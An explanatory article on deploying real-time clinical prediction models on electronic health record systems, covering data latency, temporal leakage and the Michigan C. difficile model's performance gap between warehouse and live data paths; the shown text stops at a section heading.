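# Running Real-Time Predictive Models on Electronic Health Record Systems

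## How hospital record systems store data and what a live prediction needs

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a hospital or clinic documents care, places orders and stores results. Nurses and doctors type into it, monitors and laboratory machines send it readings, and coders add diagnosis codes for billing after discharge. A predictive model is a program that takes facts from one patient's record, called features, and estimates how likely an event is, such as an infection or a transfer to intensive care. Features can include age, latest heart rate and number of earlier admissions. Researchers usually build models from the records of past patients. Running one in real time means computing the same features for patients who are in the hospital now, soon enough for staff to act on the estimate.

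In *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues (2024) estimate that 10% or less of published clinical data science tools reach real care. They attribute this partly to engineering problems. Hospital data are scattered across several systems, some of the data arrive late or never, and the data warehouse where researchers usually work does not always give easy access to them.

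### Two kinds of database

*Exploration and exploitation of clinical databases* (Safran and Chute, 1995) describes four uses of clinical databases: showing one patient's results, finding similar patients, describing a group, and analysing patterns to make predictions. Showing one patient's results takes a handful of records and has to finish while a nurse waits at the screen. The other uses may need the records of everyone the hospital has treated. Engineers have long built separate databases for these two kinds of work.

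A transactional database handles small, urgent reads and writes from thousands of staff at once, each touching a few records. It must keep their entries from overwriting one another and leave nothing half-saved if a computer fails. At hospitals that run software from Epic, a large American EHR vendor, this database is Chronicles. Connect Care's *Chronicles (Epic)*, a page for users of the Epic system in Alberta, Canada, describes its hierarchical structure as optimised for rapid access to information about patients and their encounters. The structure is like a tree, with a branch for each patient, smaller branches for each hospital stay, and individual readings at the tips. To show one patient's latest blood pressure, the software follows one branch.

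The same tree is poorly suited to a question such as "which patients in the past five years had a systolic pressure below 90 within a day of surgery?" Unless someone has built an index for that kind of question, the software has to search every patient's branch in turn. A data warehouse stores the same data in tables. One large table might hold every blood pressure the hospital has charted, with a row for each reading and columns for patient, time and value. The database can scan that table once and match its rows against a table of operations. Warehouses also keep years of history and can take in data from outside the EHR. But a warehouse is a copy, so it is only as current as its last refresh.

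A query over millions of records would also compete with nurses' charting screens for the live system's processors and disks. For this reason, Penn Medicine's *Epic Clarity*, an older page for people who need reports from the hospital's records, directs complex, data-heavy requests to the warehouse. Poddar and colleagues similarly describe data engineers as caring most about security and limiting the load on infrastructure, and say they may give a researcher's model low priority.

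Chronicles allows live reporting on a small scale. Epic's Reporting Workbench tool produces tables of current patients with chosen columns of up-to-date data, and Epic's platform for hosting hospitals' own models takes its inputs from these reports.

### From the bedside to the research warehouse

When a nurse enters a blood pressure in Hyperspace, the program that Epic users see on hospital computers, Hyperspace saves it in Chronicles. A colleague who opens the chart a moment later can see it. On some wards, the monitor sends its readings straight to the record instead. In both cases, the value is not yet in a data warehouse.

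At night, an ETL job (extract, transform, load) pulls recent data out of Chronicles, converts them from the tree into tables, and loads them into Clarity, Epic's reporting database. Penn Medicine counts more than 18,000 tables in its copy of Clarity, and course slides from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), give about 24,000. On the schedule Penn Medicine describes, the job runs from midnight to 7:30 a.m., Monday to Saturday, and nobody can use the database while it runs. Because there is no Sunday run, a blood pressure charted at 11:40 a.m. on a Saturday would reach the people who write reports at 7:30 a.m. on Monday, almost 44 hours later.

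Researchers often use data copied from Clarity rather than Clarity itself. Stanford's *Electronic Health Record*, a page for users of the university's research repository, describes the process there. Each night a job generates Clarity from a shadow copy of Chronicles. A second machine mirrors Clarity in near real time, and an export from that mirror keeps the repository no more than 12 hours behind Clarity. Because up to 24 hours can pass between nightly runs, a value can be about a day and a half old before a researcher can query it. At the University of Michigan, most researchers never use Clarity. *Healthcare AI Infrastructure*, by Erkin Ötleş, who built and installed models there, explains that another ETL job feeds a separate research warehouse, which can also hold data from insurers and wearable devices.

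Other Epic hospitals use variations of this pattern. Oregon Health & Science University updates Clarity nightly and then runs a job that uses it to fill Caboodle, another Epic warehouse, according to its *Epic Databases for Research* (2023). SickKids, the children's hospital in Toronto, finishes restoring its own copy of Clarity by 4 a.m. and derives simpler, curated tables from it, according to *Development and validation of the SickKids Enterprise-wide Data in Azure Repository (SEDAR)*.

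Copying changes the data as well as delaying them. Stanford's Clarity loses the formatting of clinical notes, and language software trained on formatted text performs worse on them. Clarity includes records from other Epic hospitals, which Stanford estimates about a quarter of its patients have, but the standard research tables leave them out. A model trained on those tables could be used on live charts that contain more information than any chart in its training data. Ötleş and his Michigan colleagues use the term infrastructure shift for a change in a model's performance caused by differences between the data pipelines used in training and in live use, and they measured it in a model that predicts hospital infections.

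Hospitals that don't use Epic can also have slow data warehouses. A Korean hospital refreshed its warehouse only once a week, too slowly to give staff a list of diagnosis codes to review each morning. *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System* describes how the hospital's engineers built an extra set of tables that are loaded every night.

Data warehouse refreshes are becoming more frequent. *The development and use of data warehousing in clinical settings*, a 2025 review, distinguishes ETL jobs that run on demand from near-real-time jobs that run several times a day and real-time jobs that process data continuously. In April 2026 the consultancy RSM reported that Epic's analytics service on Microsoft's cloud is moving from daily batch refreshes toward near-real-time ones. One health system in an RSM case study now gets its Epic data hourly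 instead of daily. An hourly refresh shortens the delay between Chronicles and the warehouse, but not the delay between a nurse writing a reading on paper and someone typing it in.

### What a model needs once it is live

A research team can wait a day for its data, but ward staff usually can't. The software has to process one patient's data in seconds, whereas the researchers had weeks to process data from thousands of patients. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*. An event triggers a request, software gathers the patient's data and prepares them exactly as it did for training, a prediction service computes a result, and the EHR shows that result to staff and logs it.

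A request for a prediction starts with a click or a timer. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023), which describes the software Stanford uses to run its own models, covers both. When a clinician signs an order for a blood test, for instance, the EHR can send the patient's identifier to the model's server. With a timer, the server starts at set intervals and must first query the EHR for the patients on the ward. The trigger also determines which patients get a prediction. A model that runs when somebody orders a test covers only patients whose doctors thought a test worthwhile, so Corbin and colleagues advise researchers to consider the trigger when they choose their training patients.

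How often these systems collect data and run their models varies a good deal. Poddar and colleagues accepted a delay of about 15 minutes at most for a model that spots deteriorating patients on general wards, and ran it every 15 minutes. The pediatric intensive care model in *P-WIN deployment* (2026) collects data every 30 minutes. UCLA's model for predicting death after surgery, described in *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality*, refreshed its list of inpatients every 15 minutes but received their features only every six hours, so a patient who worsened just after one batch could wait nearly six hours for a new score.

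A live prediction needs its features when the request arrives. Engineers call computing features from current data and delivering them on demand "feature serving". The current data are not always available. Poddar and colleagues' model, which predicts bowel surgery in patients with ulcerative colitis, needed each patient's current medication. No system provided the prescription changes that doctors made during the visit in real time, so the team had doctors type them into a form. If a request to the EHR fails, P-WIN's software uses the most recent stored data, if there are any. It can then still produce a score, but some scores are based on older values.

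Each feature must also measure the same thing in live use as it did in training. The hospital behind the deterioration model recorded blood pressure under around ten variables, depending on factors such as the type of measurement and the patient's position, and held the patient's location in two separate systems. A program that reads the wrong blood pressure variable still gets a plausible number and no error message. Differences can remain even after careful matching. The project in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (2025) mapped each feature in the historical data to its live counterpart, but some features still had different distributions once the model went live.

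Some features need data from outside the patient's current stay. Bed occupancy requires records for the whole ward, and a count of chronic illnesses requires years of history. Albu and colleagues advise computing such totals inside the hospital's database, which avoids sending everybody's records over the network for each prediction. They also advise using the same queries for training and live use.

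The score must then reach clinicians. In Epic, Corbin and colleagues can write it to a column in the patient list, a row of the flowsheet (the grid in which nurses chart vital signs), a clinician's inbox, or an alert that interrupts the order in progress. These places can hold little data. Ötleş's team stored an infection score as a flowsheet number and also wanted to adjust the alert threshold from outside Epic. The team therefore combined the alert decision and the score in one decimal number, with 1 (alert) or 0 (no alert) before the point and the score after it.

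Finally, checking the predictions requires knowing what happened to each patient. Corbin and colleagues save each prediction with its time and inputs, and a scheduled program later retrieves the outcome, such as whether a discharged patient returned to hospital within 30 days. From these records, a team can compute the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the outcome a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUROC even if every probability it reports is double what it should be.

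Careful teams collect these figures in a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data and stores its output before clinicians see any scores. Since nobody acts on the scores, they cannot change the outcomes the team checks them against. Corbin and colleagues add that a silent trial can expose a badly chosen training group, such as one from which researchers excluded patients based on facts that emerged only after the moment of prediction.

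### The standards that carry the data

A model that runs outside the EHR must exchange data with it, and much of this exchange uses standards written by Health Level Seven International (HL7).

HL7 messages, in their older and still common form, are short structured texts that one hospital system sends to another when something happens, such as an admission or a new laboratory result. The receiving system does not have to request them. When UCLA's model gave a patient a score above 0.5, an HL7 message filed "High Risk for Mortality" in the patient's record. The University of Wisconsin used HL7 messages to send clinical notes from Epic to a model that screens for opioid misuse, according to the 2025 review *Bridging the Gap*.

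FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard format and web interface that outside software uses to request particular items from the EHR, such as one patient's heart rates since midnight. Each item comes as a "resource" of a standard type, such as Patient or Observation, so in principle the same request works on different vendors' systems. In practice, reading data through FHIR is easier than writing it. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, from November 2026, describes a design that streams data through FHIR instead of using batch ETL and was meant to return alerts the same way. The test system, OpenEMR, did not allow clinical data to be written through FHIR, so the alerts had to go through OpenEMR's own interface, which ties that part of the design to one product.

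CDS (clinical decision support) Hooks is a standard by which the EHR calls outside software at set points in the workflow, such as when a clinician opens a chart or signs an order. The software can return a "card" of advice, which the EHR shows immediately. Epic supports both CDS Hooks and an older type of web service. Corbin and colleagues used the older type.

HL7 messages and CDS Hooks can both trigger a prediction because the EHR starts the exchange. With FHIR, the outside software usually has to request the data, so it often runs on a timer and works from a list of current patients.

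### What an EHR has in place of a feature store

Companies outside medicine that run many models on live data, for instance to catch card fraud, face the same split between historical and current data. Many of them use a feature store. An engineer defines a feature once, such as "number of purchases in the past hour", and the store computes it and keeps both a long, timestamped history for training and a small, fast table of the latest values for the running model. For a training set, the store can return each feature's value at the time of each past prediction.

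At an Epic hospital, historical data usually come from Clarity and the research warehouse, while current values come through Reporting Workbench, FHIR or Epic's own interfaces. Somebody has to connect each feature to the current data by hand. A query written for Clarity's tables cannot be reused unchanged in Chronicles, because Chronicles structures the data differently. Corbin and colleagues wrote mappings from the live data to the features used to train their models. Albu and colleagues are right to ask for identical extraction in training and live use, but at a hospital like this it often means writing each feature twice and checking that the two versions agree.

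As well as keeping definitions consistent, a feature store has to establish which values the model could have read at the time of prediction. In a hospital, that depends on when staff entered each value, but a warehouse may present the data as though staff had entered it immediately.

### One blood pressure, three times

Every value in a record has an event time, when the thing happened; an entry time, when somebody typed it in; and an availability time, when a model could first read it. Latency is the sum of the charting delay, from event to entry, and the pipeline delay, from entry to availability.

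In this invented example, a nurse measures a patient's systolic (upper) blood pressure on Monday evening, finds a normal 118, and charts it at once. The nightly job loads it into the warehouse at 02:00 on Tuesday. At 08:10 that morning a nurse measures a worryingly low 84, but is busy with the patient and doesn't chart it until 11:40. That reading reaches the warehouse at 02:00 on Wednesday. A model that warns of deterioration runs on Tuesday at 09:00.

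The charting delay is three and a half hours. A model that reads Chronicles has almost no pipeline delay, so the 84 is available to it at 11:40. For a model that reads the warehouse, the pipeline adds 14 hours and 20 minutes, for a total latency of 17 hours and 50 minutes. At 09:00 neither database contains the 84, so a model reading either one computes its score from 118.

A year later, a researcher builds a training set from the warehouse. One row represents this patient at 09:00 on that Tuesday, and one column is "latest systolic pressure". The natural query takes the most recent reading with an event time before 09:00 and returns 84. Every timestamp is correct and the query has no bug, but the row contains a number that nobody had entered in the record until 11:40.

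| When the model runs | Training set keyed on event time | Live model reading Chronicles | Live model reading the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:00 | 84 | 118 | 118 |
| Tuesday 12:00 | 84 | 84 | 118 |
| Wednesday 09:00 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

(The table assumes that nobody takes another reading in the meantime.)

Suppose the patient went to intensive care at 10:30. The training row then links a pressure of 84 at 09:00 with a transfer soon after. The link is real, but the running model could not have used it for this patient. Researchers call this error a temporal leak. If the researcher tests the model on other past records prepared in the same way, the test contains the same leak, which can raise the AUROC. The model's weaker performance then shows only in a silent trial or in use. Albu and colleagues note that the harm depends on how the features summarise time and how often the model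 runs, and that some small leaks may hardly matter. A daily model that relies mainly on age and past diagnoses would lose little if a blood pressure arrived late.

Each reading has an event time *e* and an availability time *a*, and the model makes its prediction at time *t*. The leaking query takes the reading with the latest *e* among those with *e* ≤ *t*. The correct query still takes the reading with the latest *e*, but only among those with *a* ≤ *t*. Albu and colleagues recommend using the time of registration in the system for features, which is equivalent if the live model reads the transactional database. If it will read a warehouse, the researcher also has to account for the delay until the next load. Otherwise, the 12:00 row in the example would still show 84, although the live model had 118.

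Laboratory results can have much longer gaps. One test can carry an order time, a planned and an actual collection time, and times for the preliminary and final results. A positive microbiology result often appears more than a day after the nurse drew the blood, so a training set that dates results by collection time would show an infection a day before any doctor could know of the result. Collection time is the right one for the outcome, though, because a condition such as kidney injury already shows in the blood when the nurse takes the sample. Albu and colleagues therefore advise extracting both the collection time and the result time wherever they differ.

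Some items have no usable time. Coders typically assign diagnosis codes after discharge, and the codes carry no timestamp, so the cautious convention is to treat them as unknown until the end of the stay. Medication orders may have a date but no hour. Albu and colleagues suggest placing them at the end of the day or, less cautiously, at noon if staff at that hospital write most orders in the morning.

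Entry times can also be misleading, because most EHR systems do not keep a full history of changes, and an extracted timestamp may mark the last edit instead of the first entry. Suppose the nurse corrects the 84 to 88 at 15:00 on Tuesday. The warehouse may then hold a single reading of 88 with an entry time of 15:00. A training set keyed on entry time would show 118 for the noon prediction, although the live model read 84 from Chronicles. This is the opposite error, because the training data omit a warning that the live model received. To catch it, the researcher needs the value's data provenance, which is the record of where it came from, who or what entered it, when, and how it changed afterwards.

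## The Michigan infection model, trained on one data path and run on another

*Clostridioides difficile* is a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, often in people who have recently taken antibiotics. Its spores survive alcohol hand gel, so hospital staff can carry it from one patient to the next. If staff knew a few days ahead who was likely to catch it, they could isolate those patients, review their antibiotics and wash with soap before entering their rooms.

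Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, ran a model of this risk on live data for a year at University of Michigan Health, which has more than 1,000 beds. They made the first careful measurement of how much accuracy a model loses when a hospital trains it on one data path and runs it on another. Other teams had compared accuracy on past and live data but had not separated the causes of the difference. For example, *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues, 2020) reported an AUROC of 0.87 on past data and 0.86 on live data for a model that predicts deaths in hospital. The two figures could be this close because nothing changed or because two changes cancelled out.

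The Michigan model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Its 8,070 features are all yes-or-no. A number such as a heart rate becomes five features, one for each fifth of the values. The team trained the model on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, in which 1,589 patients (0.9%) caught the infection. Because the team wanted to predict new infections that began in the hospital, it left out stays of less than three days and patients who tested positive in their first two days or in the two weeks before admission.

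### Two routes out of the same record

The training data came from Michigan's research warehouse. The job that filled it from Clarity ran on a varying schedule, and entries usually took between a day and a week to arrive. Laboratory results and admissions reached the warehouse through separate interfaces.

That was too slow for the live model, which needed the medications and laboratory values of patients still in the hospital. The team wrote web services to copy medications, vital signs and ward locations from Epic into near-real-time tables that lagged by less than eight hours. Eight hours is a typical nursing shift, and nurses take up to that long to record non-urgent information, so the limit reflects charting delay more than computing speed. Laboratory results and admissions came through the same interfaces that fed the warehouse.

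The live path still relied on the warehouse for older history. To list a patient's medications over the previous 90 days, the software took most rows from the warehouse and the latest ones from the near-real-time tables. For training, the team had identified inpatients by a code in the record. That code can change during a stay, so the team used the hospital's census of occupied beds to choose which patients the live model scored.

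From July 10, 2020 to June 30, 2021, the model scored every eligible adult once a day in a silent trial. It covered 26,864 stays, with 188 infections.

### Splitting the gap

Two things had changed since the team's last test on past data: the year and the data path. Patients, treatments and hospital routines differ from one year to the next, which causes temporal shift, while the new path causes infrastructure shift. To separate them, the team let the warehouse catch up and then extracted the live year again through the old path. That gave it three datasets on which to run the same unchanged model:

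- W19 holds warehouse data for July 2019 to June 2020 (25,341 stays, 157 infections).
- W20 holds warehouse data for July 2020 to June 2021.
- L20 holds what the live path delivered during the W20 period, for the same patients.

Write *p*(W19) for the model's performance on W19, and so on. The performance gap is *p*(W19) − *p*(L20). Subtracting *p*(W20) and adding it back leaves the total unchanged and splits it in two:

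gap = [*p*(W19) − *p*(W20)] + [*p*(W20) − *p*(L20)] = temporal shift + infrastructure shift

The left bracket compares two years through one path. The right bracket compares two paths for the same patients in the same months.

The AUROC was 0.778 on W19, 0.783 on W20 and 0.767 on L20. The gap is 0.778 − 0.767 = 0.011. Temporal shift is 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005, so the model did slightly better in the later year, and infrastructure shift is 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016. In 1,000 pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient, the model would give the infected patient the higher score in about 783 pairs on the W20 warehouse data and 767 on the L20 live data. Anyone comparing only W19 with L20 would have underestimated the performance lost to the new data path by about a third.

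Surprisingly, the later year was no harder to predict, even though it fell in the COVID-19 pandemic. Ötles and colleagues suggest that extra precautions stopped some patients from catching the bacterium in the hospital. If so, more of the remaining cases would be patients who had brought it in with them. Those are easier to predict, because the model has to recognise only who is susceptible, not who will be exposed as well.

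AUROC doesn't depend on the size of the scores, so the team repeated the calculation with the Brier score, which does. The Brier score is the average, over all patients, of the squared difference between the model's score and the outcome (1 for infection, 0 for none), so 0 is perfect and lower is better. For a patient with a score of 0.3, the squared difference is 0.09 if he stays well and 0.49 if he catches the infection. The team reversed the sign of the gap so that a positive gap still means worse live performance.

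| Measure | W19 | W20 | L20 | Gap | Temporal shift | Infrastructure shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 | 0.011 | −0.005 | 0.016 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.002 |

(The Brier differences do not quite match the scores because of rounding.)

By this measure, nearly all of the worsening came with the change of year and almost none with the change of data path. Ötles and colleagues call the model's calibration, the match between scores and actual frequencies, fair. That is generous, because the scores are far too high to be probabilities. This is partly because the team took each patient's highest score of the stay. Fewer than 1% of the patients caught the infection, so a model that gave everybody a score of 0.006 would have a Brier score of about 0.006. With so few infections, the Brier score is almost the same as the average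 squared score of the uninfected patients. The rise from 0.163 to 0.186 therefore means that a typical highest score rose from about 0.40 to about 0.43.

Such drift does not harm the ranking, but it matters once a hospital sets a fixed alert threshold. Kamineni, Ötleş and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of data-driven models to predict daily risk of Clostridioides difficile*, report results for a threshold based on the top 5% of earlier scores. The share of uninfected patients above it rose from 3.6% on past data to 5.0% in the live year. The share of patients above the threshold who went on to have the infection fell from 3.6% in the earlier year to 2.6% in the live one.

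### Which inputs differed

W20 and L20 cover the same patients on the same days, so the team could compare them feature by feature. Of the 8,070 features, 6,178 (77%) differed on at least one patient-day, and 1,612 (20%) differed on more than 1% of patient-days. The raw data must have differed more, because a raw value can change without changing the feature. For example, a blood pressure that a nurse corrects from 84 to 88 may well stay in the same fifth.

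The live and warehouse scores agreed better than the features did. Each patient's highest live score and highest warehouse score had a correlation of 0.9, and the two differed by more than 0.5 in only 46 stays (0.2%). Most of these large differences trace back to one breakdown. A fault in the admissions feed delayed some of the data between mid-December and February, and the pipeline failed and produced no scores on 10 of the trial's 356 days. In 41 of the 46 stays, the patient was in the hospital for many of those 10 days, usually more than seven.

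A feature's live and warehouse values can differ often and still hardly matter if the model gives the feature little weight. To find the differences that did matter, the team devised a feature-swap test. They replaced one group of features in the live dataset with the warehouse values for the same patients and days, then ran the model again. A rise in AUROC meant that the live values of those features had been reducing accuracy. The test used data from July 10 to December 21, when the live AUROC was 0.769.

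| Features taken from the warehouse | AUROC after the swap | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Medications in earlier stays | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Medications in the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Locations within the hospital | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Length of earlier stays | 0.770 | +0.001 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Earlier diagnoses | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

(Body mass index, home county and the amount of infection nearby also gained 0.001 each. The remaining groups, such as age and sex, made no difference.)

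Medication history had by far the largest effect. Laboratory results made almost no difference, as expected, because they reached both paths through one interface. Epic also sent the same ward location information down both paths, but the code in each path converted it differently. The team gave no confidence intervals for the swaps, and changes of two or three thousandths in either direction are too small to interpret. The test stopped just as the outage began, so it measured almost none of the harm from the failed days.

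In 2021 the team attributed the medication result to the way the live path joined warehouse rows to recent ones, and to the changeable codes that marked earlier stays as inpatient. Further debugging found a simpler fault, which Ötles describes in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2022). The live query cut every column off at 256 characters. Most columns were shorter than that, but medication lists were often longer, so the drugs beyond the cut never reached the model. Patients with the longest lists lost the most data, and some of them would have been at high risk, since certain antibiotics make the infection more likely. Changing one setting in the query fixed the fault.

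The thesis describes two more faults that the team found while preparing the model for use. One was that the software, to save memory, deleted a patient's past scores as soon as the patient disappeared from the census. The model needed those scores because it smoothed its daily scores by averaging them over the stay so far, and some patients disappeared in the middle of a stay. If someone admitted on March 1 was missing on March 10, they got no score that day and their average restarted on March 11, so their live scores were unlikely to match the warehouse scores from then on. Ötles suspects that patients disappeared because Epic logs a trip to a procedure as a separate visit. The team could not change the vendor's census service, so the software now keeps a patient's scores for a week after the patient last appears in the census.

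The other fault was that the live software did not consistently group diagnosis codes under their broad headings, as the training software had. This inconsistency seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly, possibly because few patients have any given diagnosis.

None of these faults would have stopped the pipeline or produced an error message. The team found them by comparing the live data with the warehouse data for the same patients.

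### How far to trust the numbers

The AUROC gap is small, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.033 to 0.056) includes zero, so the data are consistent with no gap. The intervals for infrastructure shift (−0.022 to 0.058) and temporal shift (−0.051 to 0.036) also include zero. The live year had only 188 infections, too few for a very precise AUROC estimate. Only the total Brier gap has an interval that excludes zero (0.016 to 0.110).

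The model's AUROC varied from year to year even on warehouse data alone. It scored 0.794 on stays from 2018–19, 0.016 higher than in the following year, and Ötles and colleagues attribute a difference of the same size to infrastructure. The 2018–19 score may be slightly inflated, because the team used data from 2018 to help decide which rare features to drop. Even so, one could not identify an effect of 0.016 by tracking a single model's AUROC from year to year.

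The evidence for a difference between W20 and L20 is stronger than the interval suggests. The team computed the intervals by randomly sampling each dataset separately, as though the two held different people. Both hold the same patients, with closely matching scores, so drawing the same patients from both would probably have narrowed the interval. The feature-swap test and the 256-character cut also point to a real loss. I would not rely on the figure of 0.016, but the live path was plainly worse than the warehouse in ways the team could identify.

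The Brier score has a similar oddity. The interval for its temporal part, −0.003 to 0.084, just includes zero, but the intervals around the two scores (0.161 to 0.165 for W19 and 0.184 to 0.188 for W20) do not overlap, so the upward drift in scores is probably real.

These results come from one model at one hospital in a pandemic year. The live path did not exist in 2019, so nobody can know whether it would have lowered the model's performance as much in an ordinary year. The warehouse was also still changing when the team extracted W20 in mid-2021. Most corrections arrive within 30 days of discharge, and Ötles and colleagues expect later ones to make little difference, but they note that repeating the extraction could widen the infrastructure gap.

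In his thesis, Ötles argues that a loss of accuracy can be worth fixing even when it is not statistically significant, because researchers often work hard for equally small gains by collecting more data or trying many versions of a model. Unlike a pandemic, faulty queries are within a team's control. Faults can also become more harmful over time. Mishandled diagnosis codes that do no harm this year could do considerable harm if one of those diagnoses became common.

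### Entries that change after the fact

Ötles and colleagues trace the mismatches to two causes. One is faulty live extraction, as with the ward locations. The remedy is to rebuild the live path, ideally with the same processing code as the warehouse path.

The other is that staff and software keep changing the record after the model has read it. Nurses backdate vital signs. Doctors move the start and end dates of a medication as the treatment plan changes. A laboratory test can get a new name when its first result leads to further testing. At Michigan, the flag marking a result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. A home address or body mass index may also change during a stay. The live model reads the record as it stands that day, while the warehouse later holds the corrected version.

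This makes infrastructure shift harder to interpret, because the subtraction can combine two effects in one number. Some of the 0.016 is a loss from problems engineers could fix, such as the missing drugs. Some may be an unfair advantage for the warehouse data, which include facts nobody had entered when the live model ran. Ötles argues that the two paths could match exactly with proper infrastructure, but adds that this would require accurate timestamps and entries that never change, which hospitals don't have.

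The Michigan model avoided the worst form of the problem because it used diagnoses only from earlier stays. Many researchers have been less careful. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) cites a review by Ramadan and colleagues of 92 studies that predicted events within a hospital stay from MIMIC, a public database of intensive care records. In 37 of those studies, the researchers used diagnosis codes that became final only after discharge.

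One remedy is to choose inputs that change less. The Michigan team replaced medication orders with medication administrations, the record of doses that nurses gave. An order appears earlier, but doctors often cancel or alter it. For a model that runs once a day, a stable value is worth a few hours' delay.

Albu and colleagues suggest checking whether a large share of the timestamps in a column fall exactly on the hour, such as 08:00:00. If so, they probably don't show when anyone entered the data, and as a precaution the researcher can move each one to the end of the nursing shift before training. The model then learns from slightly older information than it might have had, but not from information that wasn't yet available. Albu and colleagues expect larger discrepancies for coded procedures, which billing staff review later.

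The thorough fix is to keep every past state of the database. Ötles and colleagues cite Netflix, whose engineers built a "time machine" that recreates the data as it was at any past moment, so a new model can train on what it would have seen then. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends reconstructing and freezing the information visible at the time of each query.

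A silent trial produces such snapshots as a by-product if the team saves the inputs to each score, but they accumulate slowly. The Michigan team trained on 1,589 infections from five years of hospital stays, and its live year added 188. At that rate, the team would need more than eight years of saved inputs to match its old training set, and care would have changed by then.

Michigan later used the model in patient care. In *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI*, Tang, Shepard and colleagues (2025) compare the year before the model's rollout in late 2022 with 2023. The software calculated scores before morning rounds, showed alerts to doctors on ten units and flagged high-risk patients for pharmacists throughout the hospital. The infection rate barely changed, from 5.76 to 5.65 per 10,000 patient-days. Use of piperacillin-tazobactam,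 an antibiotic linked to the infection, fell by about a sixth, mostly through the pharmacists' reviews. The model had an AUROC of 0.822 on patients admitted in 2021, but the project included shorter stays than the silent trial, so the higher figure does not prove that the repairs worked. Tang and colleagues found the data infrastructure a much smaller obstacle than getting busy staff to act on the alerts.

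### Live tests at other hospitals

Separating the effect of a different year from the effect of a different data path requires little more than waiting and extracting the data a second time, but later teams have mostly reported only the total gap. Kamineni and colleagues applied the same modelling approach at Massachusetts General Hospital, with 799 features. The AUROC was 0.744 on stays from May to October 2019 and 0.748 on live data from the same months of 2021. They conclude that the models at both hospitals were robust to shifts in the data. They may be right, but they did not extract the live months again from the historical source, so the gap of −0.004 could combine an easier year with a worse data path, as the Michigan gap did.

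Results at Stanford were mixed. In a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results, Corbin and colleagues found that AUROCs were generally several points lower live than on past data. They listed possible causes but did not separate their effects. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes a model that estimates whether a genetic test for blood cancer will find a mutation. Its AUROC was 0.77 live and 0.76 on past data, even though an Epic update changed the names of medications during the study. However, the interval around the live figure, 0.66 to 0.87, was too wide to detect a loss the size of Michigan's.

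A London study shows the effect of late entries more clearly. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed* (Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes two models built to forecast, a day ahead, how many patients having planned surgery would need intensive care at University College London Hospitals, which use Epic. The smaller model used 31 routine features, such as laboratory results and the type of operation. The larger used 38, including some from the booking form and the assessment before surgery. Those forms were 85–95% complete in past records but only 45–55% complete in the live test, because staff had not yet filled in the rest.

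On past data the larger model did better, with a typical error of 0.98 beds a day at the busiest site against 1.10 for the smaller model. On live data the smaller model did better, with an error of 1.28 against 1.37 at that site, and it was also more accurate at the other two. The hospital's own booking record was the best of the three forecasts at the busiest site on past data, with an error of 0.96 beds, and the worst on live data, at 1.64. The live test lasted only three weeks and covered 710 operations, and a smaller share of patients went to intensive care than in the past data (11.4% against 16.5%), so the forms may not account for the whole reversal. But a team choosing on past data alone would have installed the larger model or kept using the booking record.

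## Inputs that arrive late in models of surgery length, emergency falls and opioid misuse

The London forms were half empty in the live test because staff had not yet filled them in. Elsewhere, inputs have arrived anywhere from minutes to days late. In St. Louis, a model that predicts the length of operations receives drug entries about three minutes after someone types them. In Madison, Wisconsin, a model of older patients' risk of falling could not use diagnosis codes, because coders add them days after the visit. Another Madison model screens clinical notes for opioid misuse, so it has no input until staff have written some.

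### Surgery length, re-estimated every minute

Hospitals book each operation for a planned length of time, and the plan is often wrong. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* (Jiao and Kannampallil, 2024) describes a silent trial at four hospitals in and around St. Louis of a neural network that estimates the total length of an anaesthetic and revises the estimate every minute until the anaesthetic ends.

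The hospitals use Epic, but the team took its data from AlertWatch, a commercial patient-monitoring program that reads from Epic and was already used in the operating rooms. Every minute, selected fields passed from AlertWatch to a research server, where software cleaned them, converted them to numbers and ran the model. The pipeline operated from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays, with occasional breakdowns, and captured 74% of the anaesthetics during the study.

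The room, urgency, surgical service and procedure name were fixed before the operation. The inputs that built up during it were the time elapsed, the drugs, events such as the insertion of a breathing tube, and six series of readings that included heart rate and anaesthetic gases.

Jiao and Kannampallil measured the time from an entry's arrival in the EHR to its use by the model. It averaged 3.22 minutes for drugs, 3.26 for events and 2.72 for flowsheet readings, with a standard deviation of a little over a minute for each. The near-real-time tables that Ötles and colleagues built at Michigan could lag by almost eight hours, which is acceptable for a daily infection score but makes them useless for predictions during a two-hour operation.

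The live feed did not include the surgeon's identity, which an earlier version of the model had used, so the team substituted the surgical service. Procedure names came as free text, and the 62,142 operations in the test had 42,709 different names. A model can learn little about a name that appears only once or twice.

The team trained the model on 27,028 operations that came through this same pipeline between October 2022 and January 2023, so the training data had the same gaps as the live data. This removes the main cause of infrastructure shift. Four months of data were enough because every operation has a length, whereas Michigan's infections were too rare for this approach.

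### Scoring a forecast that is a range

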